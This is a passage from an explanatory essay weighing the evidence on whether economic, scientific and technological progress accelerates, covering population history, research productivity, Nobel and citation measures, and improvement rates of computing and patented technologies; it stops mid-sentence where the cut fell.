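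Garfinkel fitted the data up to 1700 to a model in which the population's growth rate is proportional to its size raised to some power. The power came out between −0.2 and 0.5. Zero would mean exponential growth, and Kremer's simple model requires 1. Garfinkel thinks a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the record at least as well as a long, smooth acceleration. Farming societies ran on muscle, wood and wind, had little organised research, and differed from industrial ones in their laws and attitudes to commerce. He finds it implausible that a larger number of inventors matters more than these differences. He says that a model in which ideas get slightly harder to find, taken literally, implies that hunter-gatherers with today's population would soon out-innovate the modern world.

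Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed that the data for the first fifteen centuries AD are too noisy to show a trend. But he argued that removing bad data leaves the question open and doesn't favour a theory of separate phases, which needs more adjustable numbers to fit the same history. The better data after 1500 show growth speeding up over several centuries. Garfinkel answered that a long transition would produce the same pattern, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas may have caused much of the early rise in population. Roodman added that "technology" in Kremer's model already includes institutions and culture, since it covers anything that raises output from the same inputs.

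The model's assumptions are another weak point. Garfinkel found that the model may not predict hyperbolic growth under more recent estimates of a key parameter. If φ is −2, Charles Jones's later figure for the United States, and land accounts for a third of output, which makes β 3, the combined exponent is exactly 1 and growth is only exponential. But if land accounts for a tenth of output, β is 10 and growth accelerates again. Whether the loop was strong enough depends on numbers that nobody can measure for the ancient world.

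A newer analysis, Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, uses population data from 10,000 BC to 2023. It finds slow exponential growth at first, then a gradual acceleration, with hyperbolic growth only from about 1700. This supports Garfinkel on the early period, though he prefers a single break to a gradual change. The *Cold Takes* post *A note on historical economic growth* calls the long-run data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration, which seems fair for the whole record but generous for the part before 1700.

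### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

The data since 1900 are far better, and for this period even exponential growth in total factor productivity (TFP) has been challenged. Economists use TFP as a rough measure of technology. Its growth is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of more labour and capital.

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that total factor productivity grows by constant amounts, not constant percentages. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) test this more fully in *Is Growth Additive?*. If US productivity is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That gain was 2.5% growth at the start, 1.25% after forty years, when productivity had doubled, and 1% after sixty. The paper fits an exponential and a linear model to the years 1947 to 1983 and projects both to 2019. The exponential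 projection ends far too high, while the linear one stays close to actual productivity.

Over the full US series, from 1890 to 2022, the linear model also does better, but only with a break in the 1930s, when the yearly gain more than tripled. In most of the 23 countries in the paper's main international sample, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors are 30% to 60% larger than the linear model's. Philippon finds no sustained acceleration even in the Asian economies known for "miracle" growth. Recent growth in the leading economies is therefore slow in percentage terms, around 1% a year in the United States. In absolute terms, he finds that US gains are steady but the euro area's have been shrinking since the late 1990s.

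Jones and colleagues say they can reject strong upward curvature but not weaker forms of it. The comparison also depends on how the models treat random shocks, which scale with productivity in one model but not in the other. Linear growth in TFP doesn't imply linear growth in living standards, because investment in capital makes output per worker curve upward even when productivity gains are steady.

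*Exponential growth is the baseline*, from The Roots of Progress, defends the older expectation. A society that always reinvests the same share of its output in research can keep its percentage growth constant. But as in Charles Jones's model, that takes ever more researchers and eventually an ever larger population. Slowing population growth might therefore explain a shortfall from exponential growth. It can't easily explain the pattern after 1947, because the research workforce in the leading economies grew very quickly for decades while the yearly gain stayed the same.

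For the more distant past, Philippon finds that the yearly gain stepped up in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Each step raised the percentage growth rate, which then declined until the next one. Hanson's history also has separate jumps, but growth does not slow within each phase.

### Which periods pass the three tests

The data from before about 1700 are too poor to meet even the first test, a sustained rise in the percentage growth rate. Growth was certainly faster in recent centuries than in the Stone Age, but the data don't show whether the rate rose steadily, jumped with the spread of farming, or did both.

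World population grew at an increasing rate from about 1700 to the 1960s. In Kremer's figures, it grew by 0.3% a year after 1700, 0.6% after 1800, 0.8% after 1900 and 2% after 1960. Growth in world output also accelerated. The cause is disputed, because a mixture of slow-growing and fast-growing sectors could produce the same rise.

The world as a whole passes the second test, which allows for extra people and money from outside, because its growing population was part of the loop. But invention taken alone fails the test in Kremer's simple model, because the average person in the model never becomes more inventive.

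The third test is whether the field's own products caused the rise. From 1700 to the 1960s, they probably did in part. Better technology clearly allowed more people to live. There is also a good theory of why more people would speed up invention, and evidence from the isolated regions supports it. But coal, new crops and organised science arrived in the same centuries, and their effects are hard to separate with only one world history to study.

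Population has failed the first test outright since the late 1960s, and so has US productivity, whose percentage growth has fallen. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which was very fast by historical standards. But Roodman points out that part of this growth came from poorer countries such as China catching up with richer ones. Much of that catch-up growth came from the spread of existing technology, and it will fade as the gap closes.

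## Research effort and results in science

Scientific results include microscopes, computers and statistical methods, which help scientists get further results, and societies have given science more people and money for centuries. Both could make progress accelerate, but François Chollet thinks science advances at a roughly constant pace. In his 2012 post, he says that physicists didn't understand physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, and that those fifty years may even have brought slightly less progress than the fifty before. In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he uses science as his main example of a system that improves itself without exploding.

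### Chollet's model of a field

The 2012 post explains the constant pace with a small simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact between 0 and 100 and a random required effort between 0 and 100. Researchers enter the field one at a time. Each has 100 points of effort to spend over a career and picks the remaining discoveries that add up to the most impact. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Later researchers achieve less because the first has already taken the discoveries that are both important and easy.

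Chollet concludes that impact per researcher falls exponentially as a field ages. Meanwhile, the number of scientists has grown exponentially, and earlier discoveries have given them better tools. He argues that these effects cancel out, so progress is linear. Discoveries such as the transistor can also open up new fields, but he thinks big new ideas come from a limited pool too, so they arrive at a steady rate even with exponentially more people looking for them.

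Impact per researcher falls in the simulation, but not exponentially. An exponential fall would shrink each researcher's impact by the same factor, whereas the second achieves 39% as much as the first and the third achieves 79% as much as the second. If researchers always take the discoveries with the most impact per unit of effort, Chollet's assumptions make total impact grow roughly with the square root of the number of researchers so far. That rule predicts 816, 338 and 260 points for the first three, close to his results. It also means that four times as many researchers achieve twice as much in total. If the number of researchers in a field grew exponentially, progress would at first be exponential too, at half that growth rate, and the field would later run out of discoveries. Progress wouldn't become linear, so the claim of linear progress has to rest on the historical record, not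 the model.

Chollet had no data for the model and presented it as something from "a random blog". In the 2019 interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he calls the argument an intuition and adds two further reasons for steady progress. One is friction: as the number of researchers grows, they spend more time keeping up with each other, and new experiments need costlier equipment because scientists have already done the cheap ones. The other is that science works like a market. If a society invests less and progress slows, easier discoveries remain available until somebody makes them. This could explain why progress is steady, but not why science would advance by constant amounts rather than constant percentages.

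The 2012 post also applies the model to an AI that researches AI. Suppose its first discovery is worth 100 points, the next 50, then 25, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 200. If the AI's speed depends on its total knowledge, it can never work more than twice as fast as it did after the first discovery. Meanwhile, the value of each new discovery shrinks towards zero, and the tenth is worth only 0.2 points. But the limit on total knowledge is an assumption, and Chollet grants that a large enough supply of big discoveries could allow exponential progress for a while.

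### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the 2017 essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He broadly agrees that science has progressed linearly in recent decades. He mostly blames human bureaucracies, though he allows that physics may be running out of things to discover. He doubts that either explanation is much evidence about machines. He argues that human brains can't grow to hold everything a field has learned and that every new scientist has to start from nothing, whereas software can be copied.

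Yudkowsky also disputes Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but still had to wait for their computers, progress might speed up 50-fold. If the computers were 1,000 times faster and the researchers stayed the same, he guesses the gain would be at most fivefold. These are guesses, but the comparison is useful because it focuses on which input is holding progress back. That is hard to tell from the history of science, because computers and laboratories have improved enormously over the centuries while the human brain has stayed the same.

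As evidence that large groups work together inefficiently, he cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with guidance from four strong players. If a thousand brains can't outplay one slightly better brain, then the slow returns to adding more scientists may reflect the difficulty of coordinating people rather than the difficulty of understanding nature. But one game is weak evidence, and chess is unusually hard to divide up, whereas a hundred laboratories can test a hundred drugs at once.

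Yudkowsky is less convincing when he uses world output to refute Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't progress exponentially in practice. World output has grown exponentially or faster over long periods, but population, capital and education grew too. Chollet's claim is about what science achieves with exponentially growing resources, and a chart of output doesn't show that.

### How fast science has grown

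Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, made the best-known early measurements. In *Science Since Babylon* (1961), he counted scientific journals from the first ones in 1665 and found that their number grew about tenfold every fifty years, doubling about every 15. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he argued that science couldn't keep growing this way, because the population was growing far more slowly and scientists would eventually outnumber people. He expected growth to level off in an S-curve.

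The growth has lasted much longer than his argument might suggest. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combines four publication databases and estimates that the number of papers published each year has grown by about 4.1% a year since modern science began, doubling every 17 years. The rate has varied with industrialisation and war, and a curve with five separate growth periods fits the data better than a single exponential.

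An earlier estimate, *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014), found that the growth of science accelerated sharply, from less than 1% a year until the middle of the eighteenth century to 2% to 3% until the period between the world wars, and 8% to 9% after that. But the estimate for the early period relied on how often modern papers cite older ones. Scientists forget old papers, so this method underestimates how much early science there was and exaggerates recent growth.

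Even a real acceleration in papers wouldn't show that discovery had sped up. Chollet treats papers as a measure of how many people work in science, because he expects the average scientist to publish roughly as many as before. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled about every fifty years from 1500 to 1900 (1.4% a year) and then rose about tenfold in fifty years (4.7% a year). If discovery stayed linear while the number of scientists grew at a rising rate, returns to effort must have fallen faster in the twentieth century than before.

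### Results per researcher

The most thorough attempt to compare effort with results is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They avoid having to judge the importance of discoveries by choosing fields in which progress has an obvious unit, such as transistors per chip or bushels per acre. They then calculate

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

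The effective number of researchers is usually research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. A laboratory that spends ten times that wage on people and equipment counts as ten researchers, even if it employs only six.

Scott Alexander's *Is Science Slowing Down?*, on Slate Star Codex, illustrates the chip result with round numbers. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year throughout. If that took 1,000 people in 1971, it now takes 18,000, so each person contributes an eighteenth as much to the yearly percentage gain.

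| | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, since the early 1970s | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Soybeans, since the 1960s | up 6- to 24-fold | down by about the same factor |
| New drugs, 1970 to 2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
| US economy, since the 1930s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

Research productivity for chips fell by about 7% a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Is it getting harder for research to boost productivity* (2020). Estimates for soybeans vary with how broadly one defines crop research. Soybean yields kept growing by about 1% a year, while corn yield growth seems to have slowed even though research on corn also expanded. Across the whole economy, research productivity fell by more than research effort rose because growth in total factor productivity also slowed.

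The trend in medicine is less uniform. Bloom and colleagues count new molecular entities, which are compounds that no approved drug has used before. Research productivity by this measure had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but a rise in approvals then reversed part of the fall. For cancer, they measure research productivity as the years of life added by better survival, relative to the number of research papers on the disease. It rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell steeply. So a field's productivity can rise for a decade or so even if the long-run trend is down.

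### Percentages or amounts

Critics object that the calculation divides a percentage by a number of people. If a field improves by the same percentage every year with a growing workforce, research productivity falls by definition, even when each researcher adds more in absolute terms than before. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why this should be the benchmark, and the OECD considers the choice of metric central to the dispute. The Roots of Progress compares the calculation to dividing a start-up's percentage growth by its number of employees, which nobody does because everyone expects a company to need more staff as it grows. It adds that, by the paper's own admission, a more accurate title would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

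Michael Webb, who co-wrote the paper, defended the use of percentages when people raised this objection at a conference that Alexander attended. A new material that makes room for 5% more transistors does so whether the chip has a hundred transistors or a million. If a typical discovery in a field works like this, a fixed number of researchers making discoveries at a constant rate would produce exponential growth. A fall in percentage growth per researcher would then mean that each researcher was making fewer or smaller discoveries.

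How much the objection matters depends on the field. For chips, it reverses the result. Forty years of growth at 35% makes the yearly gain in transistors about 160,000 times larger, so with 18 times as many people, each one adds about 9,000 times as many transistors as in 1971. For drugs, it makes no difference, because Bloom and his co-authors counted new drugs rather than percentage growth, and found that each unit of effort produced a fifth as many as before. It doesn't change the result for the US economy either. Philippon found that total factor productivity has risen by a roughly constant amount each year since 1947. The research workforce has grown many times over in that period, so the gain per researcher has fallen in absolute terms too.

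Even if the criticism is correct, the chip record also isn't evidence of self-accelerating progress. Engineers sustained a constant rate of 35% a year for decades, and they did so with a rapidly growing workforce.

### What should we have expected?

Scott Alexander argues that the findings of Bloom and colleagues shouldn't surprise anyone, because constant progress from exponentially growing effort should be the default expectation. If US economic growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be about 50% a year, and somebody earning $30,000 in 2000 would have earned about $50 million in 2018. Psychology began with perhaps ten people, who might have made ten discoveries worthy of a textbook. It now has about 100,000 experimenters, but nobody expects each generation of them to make 100,000 such discoveries. By Alexander's estimate, ancient Greece had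 about a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West, yet its scientists worked out the size of the Earth and how to predict eclipses.

These examples rule out results that rise in proportion to effort, but they don't show that results should stay constant. If 25 times as many researchers had doubled the growth rate, from 2% to 4%, growth would have accelerated without the world seeming absurd. Slate Star Codex concedes that the argument doesn't explain why progress is steady, and says it sounds "a little like 'God wouldn't design the universe that way'".

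Another attendee asked Alexander whether this means science will stagnate, since the number of researchers can't grow exponentially forever. He replied that people have often wrongly declared exponential trends impossible, as they might have done with Moore's law in 1970. He added that AI might take over research before the world runs out of researchers. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* likewise says that falling research productivity doesn't by itself mean progress will stop, and that many readers outside academic economics have misunderstood the finding. The Roots of Progress points out that research productivity seems to have been falling even in the early twentieth century, when the economy was growing fastest.

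### Judging the discoveries themselves

Figures for transistors and crop yields measure technology rather than scientific understanding. The New World notes that the evidence for the Big Bang and the discoveries of dark energy and the Higgs boson changed physics but hardly affected economic growth. Measuring progress in understanding requires judging how important discoveries are.

In 2018 the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked physicists, chemists and life scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and choose the more important one. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* gives the example of the Compton effect, which won in 1927, against giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007. Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often discoveries from each decade were chosen. Physicists rated work from the 1910s through the 1930s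 above almost everything since. In chemistry and medicine, later discoveries did slightly better than earlier ones. Chollet describes the results as flat across all disciplines, which leaves out the decline in physics.

The survey is better evidence than it may appear because the number of Nobel Prizes is nearly fixed. If important discoveries had become much more common, the Nobel committees would have had more to choose from, and the winners should have become more impressive. But a choice between two discoveries shows only which one a scientist prefers, not by how much, so the survey can't distinguish a slight rise from a steep one. There has also been more time for the importance of older work to become clear.

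The record stops at the end of the 1980s because the Nobel committees had so far honoured only three discoveries made since 1990, according to Collison and Nielsen's article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). Collison and Nielsen find that suggestive in itself. Clancy reports that about 90% of awards before the 1970s went to papers from the previous twenty years, compared with about half by 2015. Recent work may be weaker, but the longer wait could also mean that good discoveries piled up faster than the committees could reward them.

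In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) tried to avoid relying on opinions by measuring disruption with citations. If later papers cite a discovery but not the earlier work it built on, the discovery has probably replaced that work and scores close to 1. If they cite both, it has probably extended the earlier work and scores lower, down to −1. Across 45 million papers, the average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant. This resembles Chollet's picture of steady results from growing effort, with more minor papers pulling down the average.

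*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst and colleagues, 2024) traces the decline to faulty database records. Some papers are listed with no references, often because nobody entered them. Later papers can't cite references that aren't listed, so any of these papers that gets cited receives the maximum disruptiveness score of 1. Such records are more common among older papers, which makes the past look more disruptive. Holst and colleagues found that most of the decline disappears when these records are removed. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains even with their critics' preferred data, measure and exclusions. Both sides could be right if the decline is real but much smaller than 90%. Reference lists have also grown longer, which makes later papers more likely to cite something on them and so lowers scores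 for reasons unrelated to originality.

Practical results are easier to agree on. In *Pushing the Complexity Barrier*, the physicist Gros examines life expectancy, which has risen linearly for about 170 years, and fifty years of improvement in weather forecasts. He concludes that results grow much more slowly than the resources spent on them. For forecasts, however, steady gains in days could reflect exponential gains in accuracy, because small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow roughly exponentially as a forecast runs forward. Each extra day of useful forecast therefore requires cutting those errors by about the same factor.

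### Why more researchers don't bring proportionally more results

Alexander favours the explanation central to Chollet's simulation, that scientists made the easy discoveries first. In 1669, a man discovered phosphorus, the first element discovered in modern times, by studying his own urine. To produce element 117, an American reactor had to make a rare isotope of berkelium, and a Russian accelerator had to bombard it with a special form of calcium. The product lasted for milliseconds. The Roots of Progress adds that we should expect discoveries to get harder, because early researchers would have tried to choose the best opportunities.

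The economist Benjamin Jones proposed another mechanism in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying for longer or by specialising, and specialists need bigger teams to combine the same range of knowledge. In US patent records, Jones found that inventors' age at first invention rose by about 0.6 years per decade. Inventors also worked in larger teams and moved between fields less often. This mechanism is a negative feedback loop, because past research increases the training that new researchers need.

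Crowding may slow progress as well. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied about 90 million papers and found that when a field publishes more papers each year, citations concentrate on already famous ones. They suggest that scientists with too many new papers to read fall back on well-known work, so new ideas struggle to get attention. If so, adding researchers to a field would make good work harder to notice, as well as leading to duplicated work.

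Another explanation is that scientific institutions work badly. Some of the people at Alexander's conference blamed long temporary contracts, endless grant applications and clueless funders. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* also suggests that flawed research processes may be holding productivity down, and The New World says that review panels favour safe but mediocre projects. Alexander doubts that this can be the main cause, because returns have fallen in too many fields over too long a period. His examples include sports, where records haven't improved faster as more people compete. Sport is a poor comparison, since a runner's body has limits that a science may not have. But his point about timing is good, because an academic system that got worse in recent decades can't explain diminishing returns that began long before.

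Which explanation is right affects what a better tool could fix. Software that can draw on the existing literature might remove much of the burden of training and help with crowding, but it couldn't replenish the supply of easy discoveries.

### AI tools in the sciences

Recent studies link AI tools to more papers, but the evidence on the breadth of research is mixed. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) examined 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, and follow-up papers engaged with each other 22% less. The likely reason is that AI works best where there is already plenty of data, which draws scientists towards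 the same established problems.

Much of the gap between users and non-users probably arises because new tools are adopted more by ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories, who would publish more anyway. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) partly addresses this by following the same researchers over time. After they seemed to start using language models to write, their output rose by about a third on a large preprint site for physics and computing, and by more than half on sites for biology and social science. They also cited a wider range of earlier work, in contrast to the narrowing of topics. But polished writing stopped being a sign of quality, and among papers that a model had probably helped to write, those with more elaborate prose were less likely to be published in a journal.

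Counting papers was already a poor way to measure scientific progress, and it gets worse when software makes papers easier to write. Neither study shows that important discoveries are arriving faster. Both studies mostly cover tools that help with data analysis or writing, not the newer systems that carry out long research tasks by themselves.

### Feedback without acceleration

None of these long records shows a sustained rise in the percentage rate of improvement, so science fails the first test, but its feedback loop may still be strong. In a hypothetical field, discoveries get 7% harder to make every year, while the workforce grows by 4% a year and better instruments make each researcher about 3% faster each year. Discoveries then arrive at a constant rate, which doesn't reveal how much the instruments help. Without the better instruments, the rate of discovery would fall by about 3%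 a year and halve in about 24 years.

Element 117 is an example of science speeding itself up. Its discovery required accelerators, a reactor and a rare isotope that all came out of earlier physics, and no number of seventeenth-century chemists could have found the element without them. Chollet agrees that this happens, but he thinks the gain goes into overcoming the growing difficulty of the work.

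Steady progress doesn't show how strong the loop is, because powerful tools combined with fast-rising difficulty can produce the same record as weak tools combined with slowly rising difficulty. In the chip industry, the loop appears to be strong. If each researcher had kept adding only as many transistors a year as in 1971, forty years of 35% growth would have taken about 160,000 times as many people, not 18 times. Some of that difference comes from better tools, and some arises because, as Webb points out, a 5% improvement is worth more on a bigger chip. Transistor counts alone can't separate the two effects.

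## Rates of improvement across many technologies

Transistor counts grew at a constant rate for decades, but chips are only the latest of several technologies used to build computers. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil argues that progress accelerates across the whole sequence, and that each technology's S-curve should be steeper than the last. When engineers reach the limits of one technology, they switch to another, as computer makers switched to transistors when vacuum tubes couldn't get much smaller. They develop the new technology with the tools and methods of the old one, so he expects it to progress faster.

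He also says that as computing gets cheaper and more useful, people spend more on improving it, and that this feedback loop makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially. So by his account, part of the acceleration comes from extra research effort. That effort counts as part of the loop only if sales of computing paid for it.

According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil traces the law back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge. Nobody can measure a growth rate for most of that history, but records of prices and speeds exist for computing.

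### A century of computing

Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy, starting with the mechanical machines of 1900. The points curve upwards even on a logarithmic scale. In the 2001 essay, he says speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. By those figures, the growth rate rose from 26% a year to 41% and then 100%, which would pass the first test.

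In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 devices and compared them with calculation by hand. One unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. In 1909, a Burroughs adding machine made a clerk about six times as fast. Nordhaus estimates the total gain over hand calculation at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the standard. He finds a major break in the trend around the Second World War. In an earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), he put the gain in the century before the war at perhaps tenfold, or about 2% a year. Most of the trillionfold gain since 1900 must therefore have come after 1940, at an average of more than 50% a year.

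This is hard to reconcile with steady growth of 26% a year from 1910 to 1950, which would have made computing about 10,000 times cheaper. If Nordhaus is right about the years before the war, a roughly thousandfold improvement came in the 1940s, when builders moved from gears to relays and vacuum tubes. Kurzweil's average would then combine three slow decades with one very fast one. The growth rate certainly rose, but a single jump is not enough to pass the first test.

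Nordhaus's break also comes at about the time his measure changes. Until about 1944 he uses addition speed, then broader formulas, and finally the test programs that computer scientists run on modern machines. The gain since the war is far too large for a change of measure to explain, though the size and date of the jump depend partly on how he joined the measures. He also leaves out the costs and benefits of software and networks, which matter much more for a modern computer than for an adding machine.

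### Six series that bend upwards

*What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for computer science, also describes a century of exponential growth that seemed to be getting faster. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested this impression statistically, using six series on the performance and cost of storage, transmission and calculation. Five of them go back to the nineteenth century. Each series includes only devices that set a new record, so the storage series runs from punch cards to magnetic and optical disks.

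They fitted a flexible curve that can grow more slowly than an exponential, at the same rate, or faster. One number, λ, sets its shape (unrelated to the λ for duplicated research). At zero, the curve is exponential. If λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic, and the doubling time shrinks in a straight line until it reaches zero in some year T:

doubling time = 0.693 · |λ| · (T − year)

If λ were −0.1, for example, the doubling time would fall by about seven years per century, say from eight years to one. Nagy and his co-authors found a negative λ in all six series and could reject constant exponential growth in each. They corrected for the tendency of a device that beats the trend to be followed by others that beat it. Without that correction, a few above-trend decades in a row would look like stronger evidence than they are.

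It is much less clear which kind of acceleration occurred. The hyperbola was compared with Kurzweil's double exponential and with two exponentials joined at a single break, using a score that penalises extra parameters. The curve with one break scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the hyperbola scored better than the double exponential in four. All the differences were too small to pick a winner, and the dates at which the hyperbolas go to infinity were too uncertain to be meaningful.

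A hyperbola or a double exponential would pass the first test, but a curve with one break would not. Nagy and colleagues are wary of the broken curve because anyone who allows one break has no good reason to rule out more. They quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". The warning also applies to Kurzweil's three periods.

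Outside information technology, *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports faster-than-exponential improvement in small arms over 800 years, from bows to modern rifles. This is weak evidence, because the analysis derives both the measure of performance and the growth curve from the same historical data. The energy of the arrow or bullet, an obvious measure to choose in advance, shows no such trend. With enough freedom to combine variables, such as range, weight and rate of fire in this case, it may be possible to find a measure that accelerates in almost any field.

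### Constant rates with a lot of luck

The larger datasets mostly show technologies improving at constant percentage rates. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* calls exponential trends "surprisingly common". Christopher Magee and colleagues collected data on 28 technologies, including electric motors and medical scanners, and found annual improvement rates from 3% to 65%. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) found that a random walk around an exponential best describes long-run progress. In this model, each year's improvement is the technology's usual percentage plus or minus a random amount, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended.

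Luck of this kind can easily look like acceleration. Suppose a coin toss decides each year whether a technology improves by 20% or not at all, for an average of 10% a year. About one technology in 28 will average 4% or less over the first five years and 16% or more over the next five, even though the odds of improvement stayed the same. Anyone who looks through enough charts will find some cases like this.

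The constant rates don't necessarily contradict the six series that bend upwards. A doubling time that falls from eight years to one over a century falls by an average of only about eight months per decade, and noise in the data could hide that. Most technologies also have much shorter records than computing. A constant rate over thirty years is therefore good evidence against rapid acceleration but poor evidence against slow acceleration.

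Particle colliders show how S-curves can combine into a steady trend. *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (Shiltsev, 2011) follows the Tevatron, an American collider, through about 30 upgrades between 2001 and 2011. Each upgrade raised the rate of particle collisions by about 14% on average, for a 50-fold increase overall. The collision rate grew by more than 300% a year during the start-up, about 65% a year from 2002 to 2007 and about 12% a year after that, as the engineers ran out of improvements. But the energy of the world's leading accelerators rose at a roughly constant rate of more than 20% a year from 1930 to 1990, because designers replaced each type of machine with one that reached two to seven times the energy.

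This fits Kurzweil's idea that technologies take over from one another, but the sequence didn't speed up. Shiltsev suggests that trends are exponential because engineers set their targets as percentages of what they have already achieved. He also finds that the main measure of progress in fusion reactors grew by about 52% a year from 1969 to 1999, slightly faster than transistors per chip. Yet fusion was still some way from a self-sustaining reaction, so fast improvement doesn't mean a technology has become useful.

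### An estimate for nearly every patented technology

Long performance records exist for only a few dozen technologies, so *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patents to estimate how fast technologies improve. It sorts about five million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015 by two official classification systems, one American and one international, and treats patents in the same pair of classes as one technology, such as combustion engines. This gives 1,757 technologies with at least 100 patents each, which together cover 97% of the patents.

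They then measured how central each technology's patents are in the citation network. A patent is central if many chains of citations linking earlier inventions to later ones pass through it. To avoid favouring old patents or heavily cited fields, they compared each score with the scores from 1,000 randomly rearranged versions of the network. The resulting centrality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was a fairly good predictor of the improvement rates of 30 technologies with measured records, so they used it to estimate the rest. In their formula, an increase of 0.1 in average centrality nearly doubles the estimated rate.

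| Technology | Estimated improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Network management software | 228.8% |
| Engine-control software | 175.9% |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% |
| Combustion engines | 14.0% |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% |
| Electric motors | 8.8% |
| Lubricants | 3.4% |
| Towing hitches | 2.9% |
| Mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment | 1.9% |

The average rate of improvement is 19% a year, but more than 60% of the technologies improve by less than 12.5% a year. The 20 fastest all involve software. Vehicle parts appear at both ends of the range. Software that monitors an engine improves more than twelve times as fast as the engine itself.

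Individual estimates can be far off. An estimate of 14% a year for combustion engines implies that they become about 190 times better in forty years, which does not match drivers' experience. Measured data suggest that chips improve about seven times as fast as combustion engines. If chips improve by 36.5% a year, the figure that Singh and colleagues use for Moore's law, engines improve by about 5% a year, or sevenfold in forty years. The estimates are better for comparing broad groups of technologies than for judging a single one.

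They also can't reveal acceleration. The method assumes that every technology improves exponentially and gives each one a single rate for the whole period.

Singh and his co-authors find that the number of patents in a field explains only about 2% of the variation in rates of improvement. They conclude that ideas from other fields matter much more than the effort within a field. This comparison between fields only partly supports that conclusion, because a field with many researchers may improve no faster than one with few, yet might still slow down if half of them left, as the chip industry's growing need for researchers suggests.

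### How connected parts slow a design down

James McNerney and colleagues (2011) proposed one reason an engine improves more slowly than a chip. When engineers change one part of a design, they often have to change other parts to fit, and a gain in one place can cause a loss in another. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) built on this model.

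In the model, an engineer picks a part and tries a new version of it, which randomly changes the costs of that part and of every part connected to it. The engineer keeps the new version only if these parts cost less in total than before. As the design gets cheaper, random changes are less likely to beat it. Each time costs halve, the chance of success falls to about a quarter of what it was if a change affects two parts, because both new costs have to land in a range half as wide. If a change affects six parts, the chance falls to about one sixty-fourth. The equation is

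dC/dm = −B · C^(d+1)

C is the cost relative to the starting cost, m is the number of redesigns tried, B is a constant, and d is the number of parts affected when one part changes, including that part. A bulb that must fit only its socket has d = 2. An engine that must work with a gearbox, radiator, exhaust, fuel system and mountings has d = 6. If every part of a design has the same number of connections and B is 0.1, the number of redesigns needed is as follows.

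| Cost falls to | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part tied to one other | 15 | 75 | 315 |
| Each part tied to five others | 105 | 6,825 | 436,905 |

Halving the cost takes seven times as many attempts in the more connected design, and cutting it to an eighth takes about 1,400 times as many. If engineers try the same number of redesigns every year, progress slows in both designs.

If performance is one divided by cost, the model's returns parameter φ equals 1 − d, which is −1 for the design with one connection per part and −5 for the design with five. To accelerate through research effort, the simpler design would need more than four times as many redesigns each time its performance doubled, and the more complex one would need more than 64 times as many. Even a design with no connections has φ = 0, so in this model no technology accelerates with constant effort.

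### Why the rate can still be constant

Basnet and Magee get constant growth from this model by supposing that ideas multiply. In each period, every existing idea gets one chance to combine with another, and a quarter of the pairs produce something new. The stock of ideas then grows by 12.5% per period. The yearly improvement of a technology is

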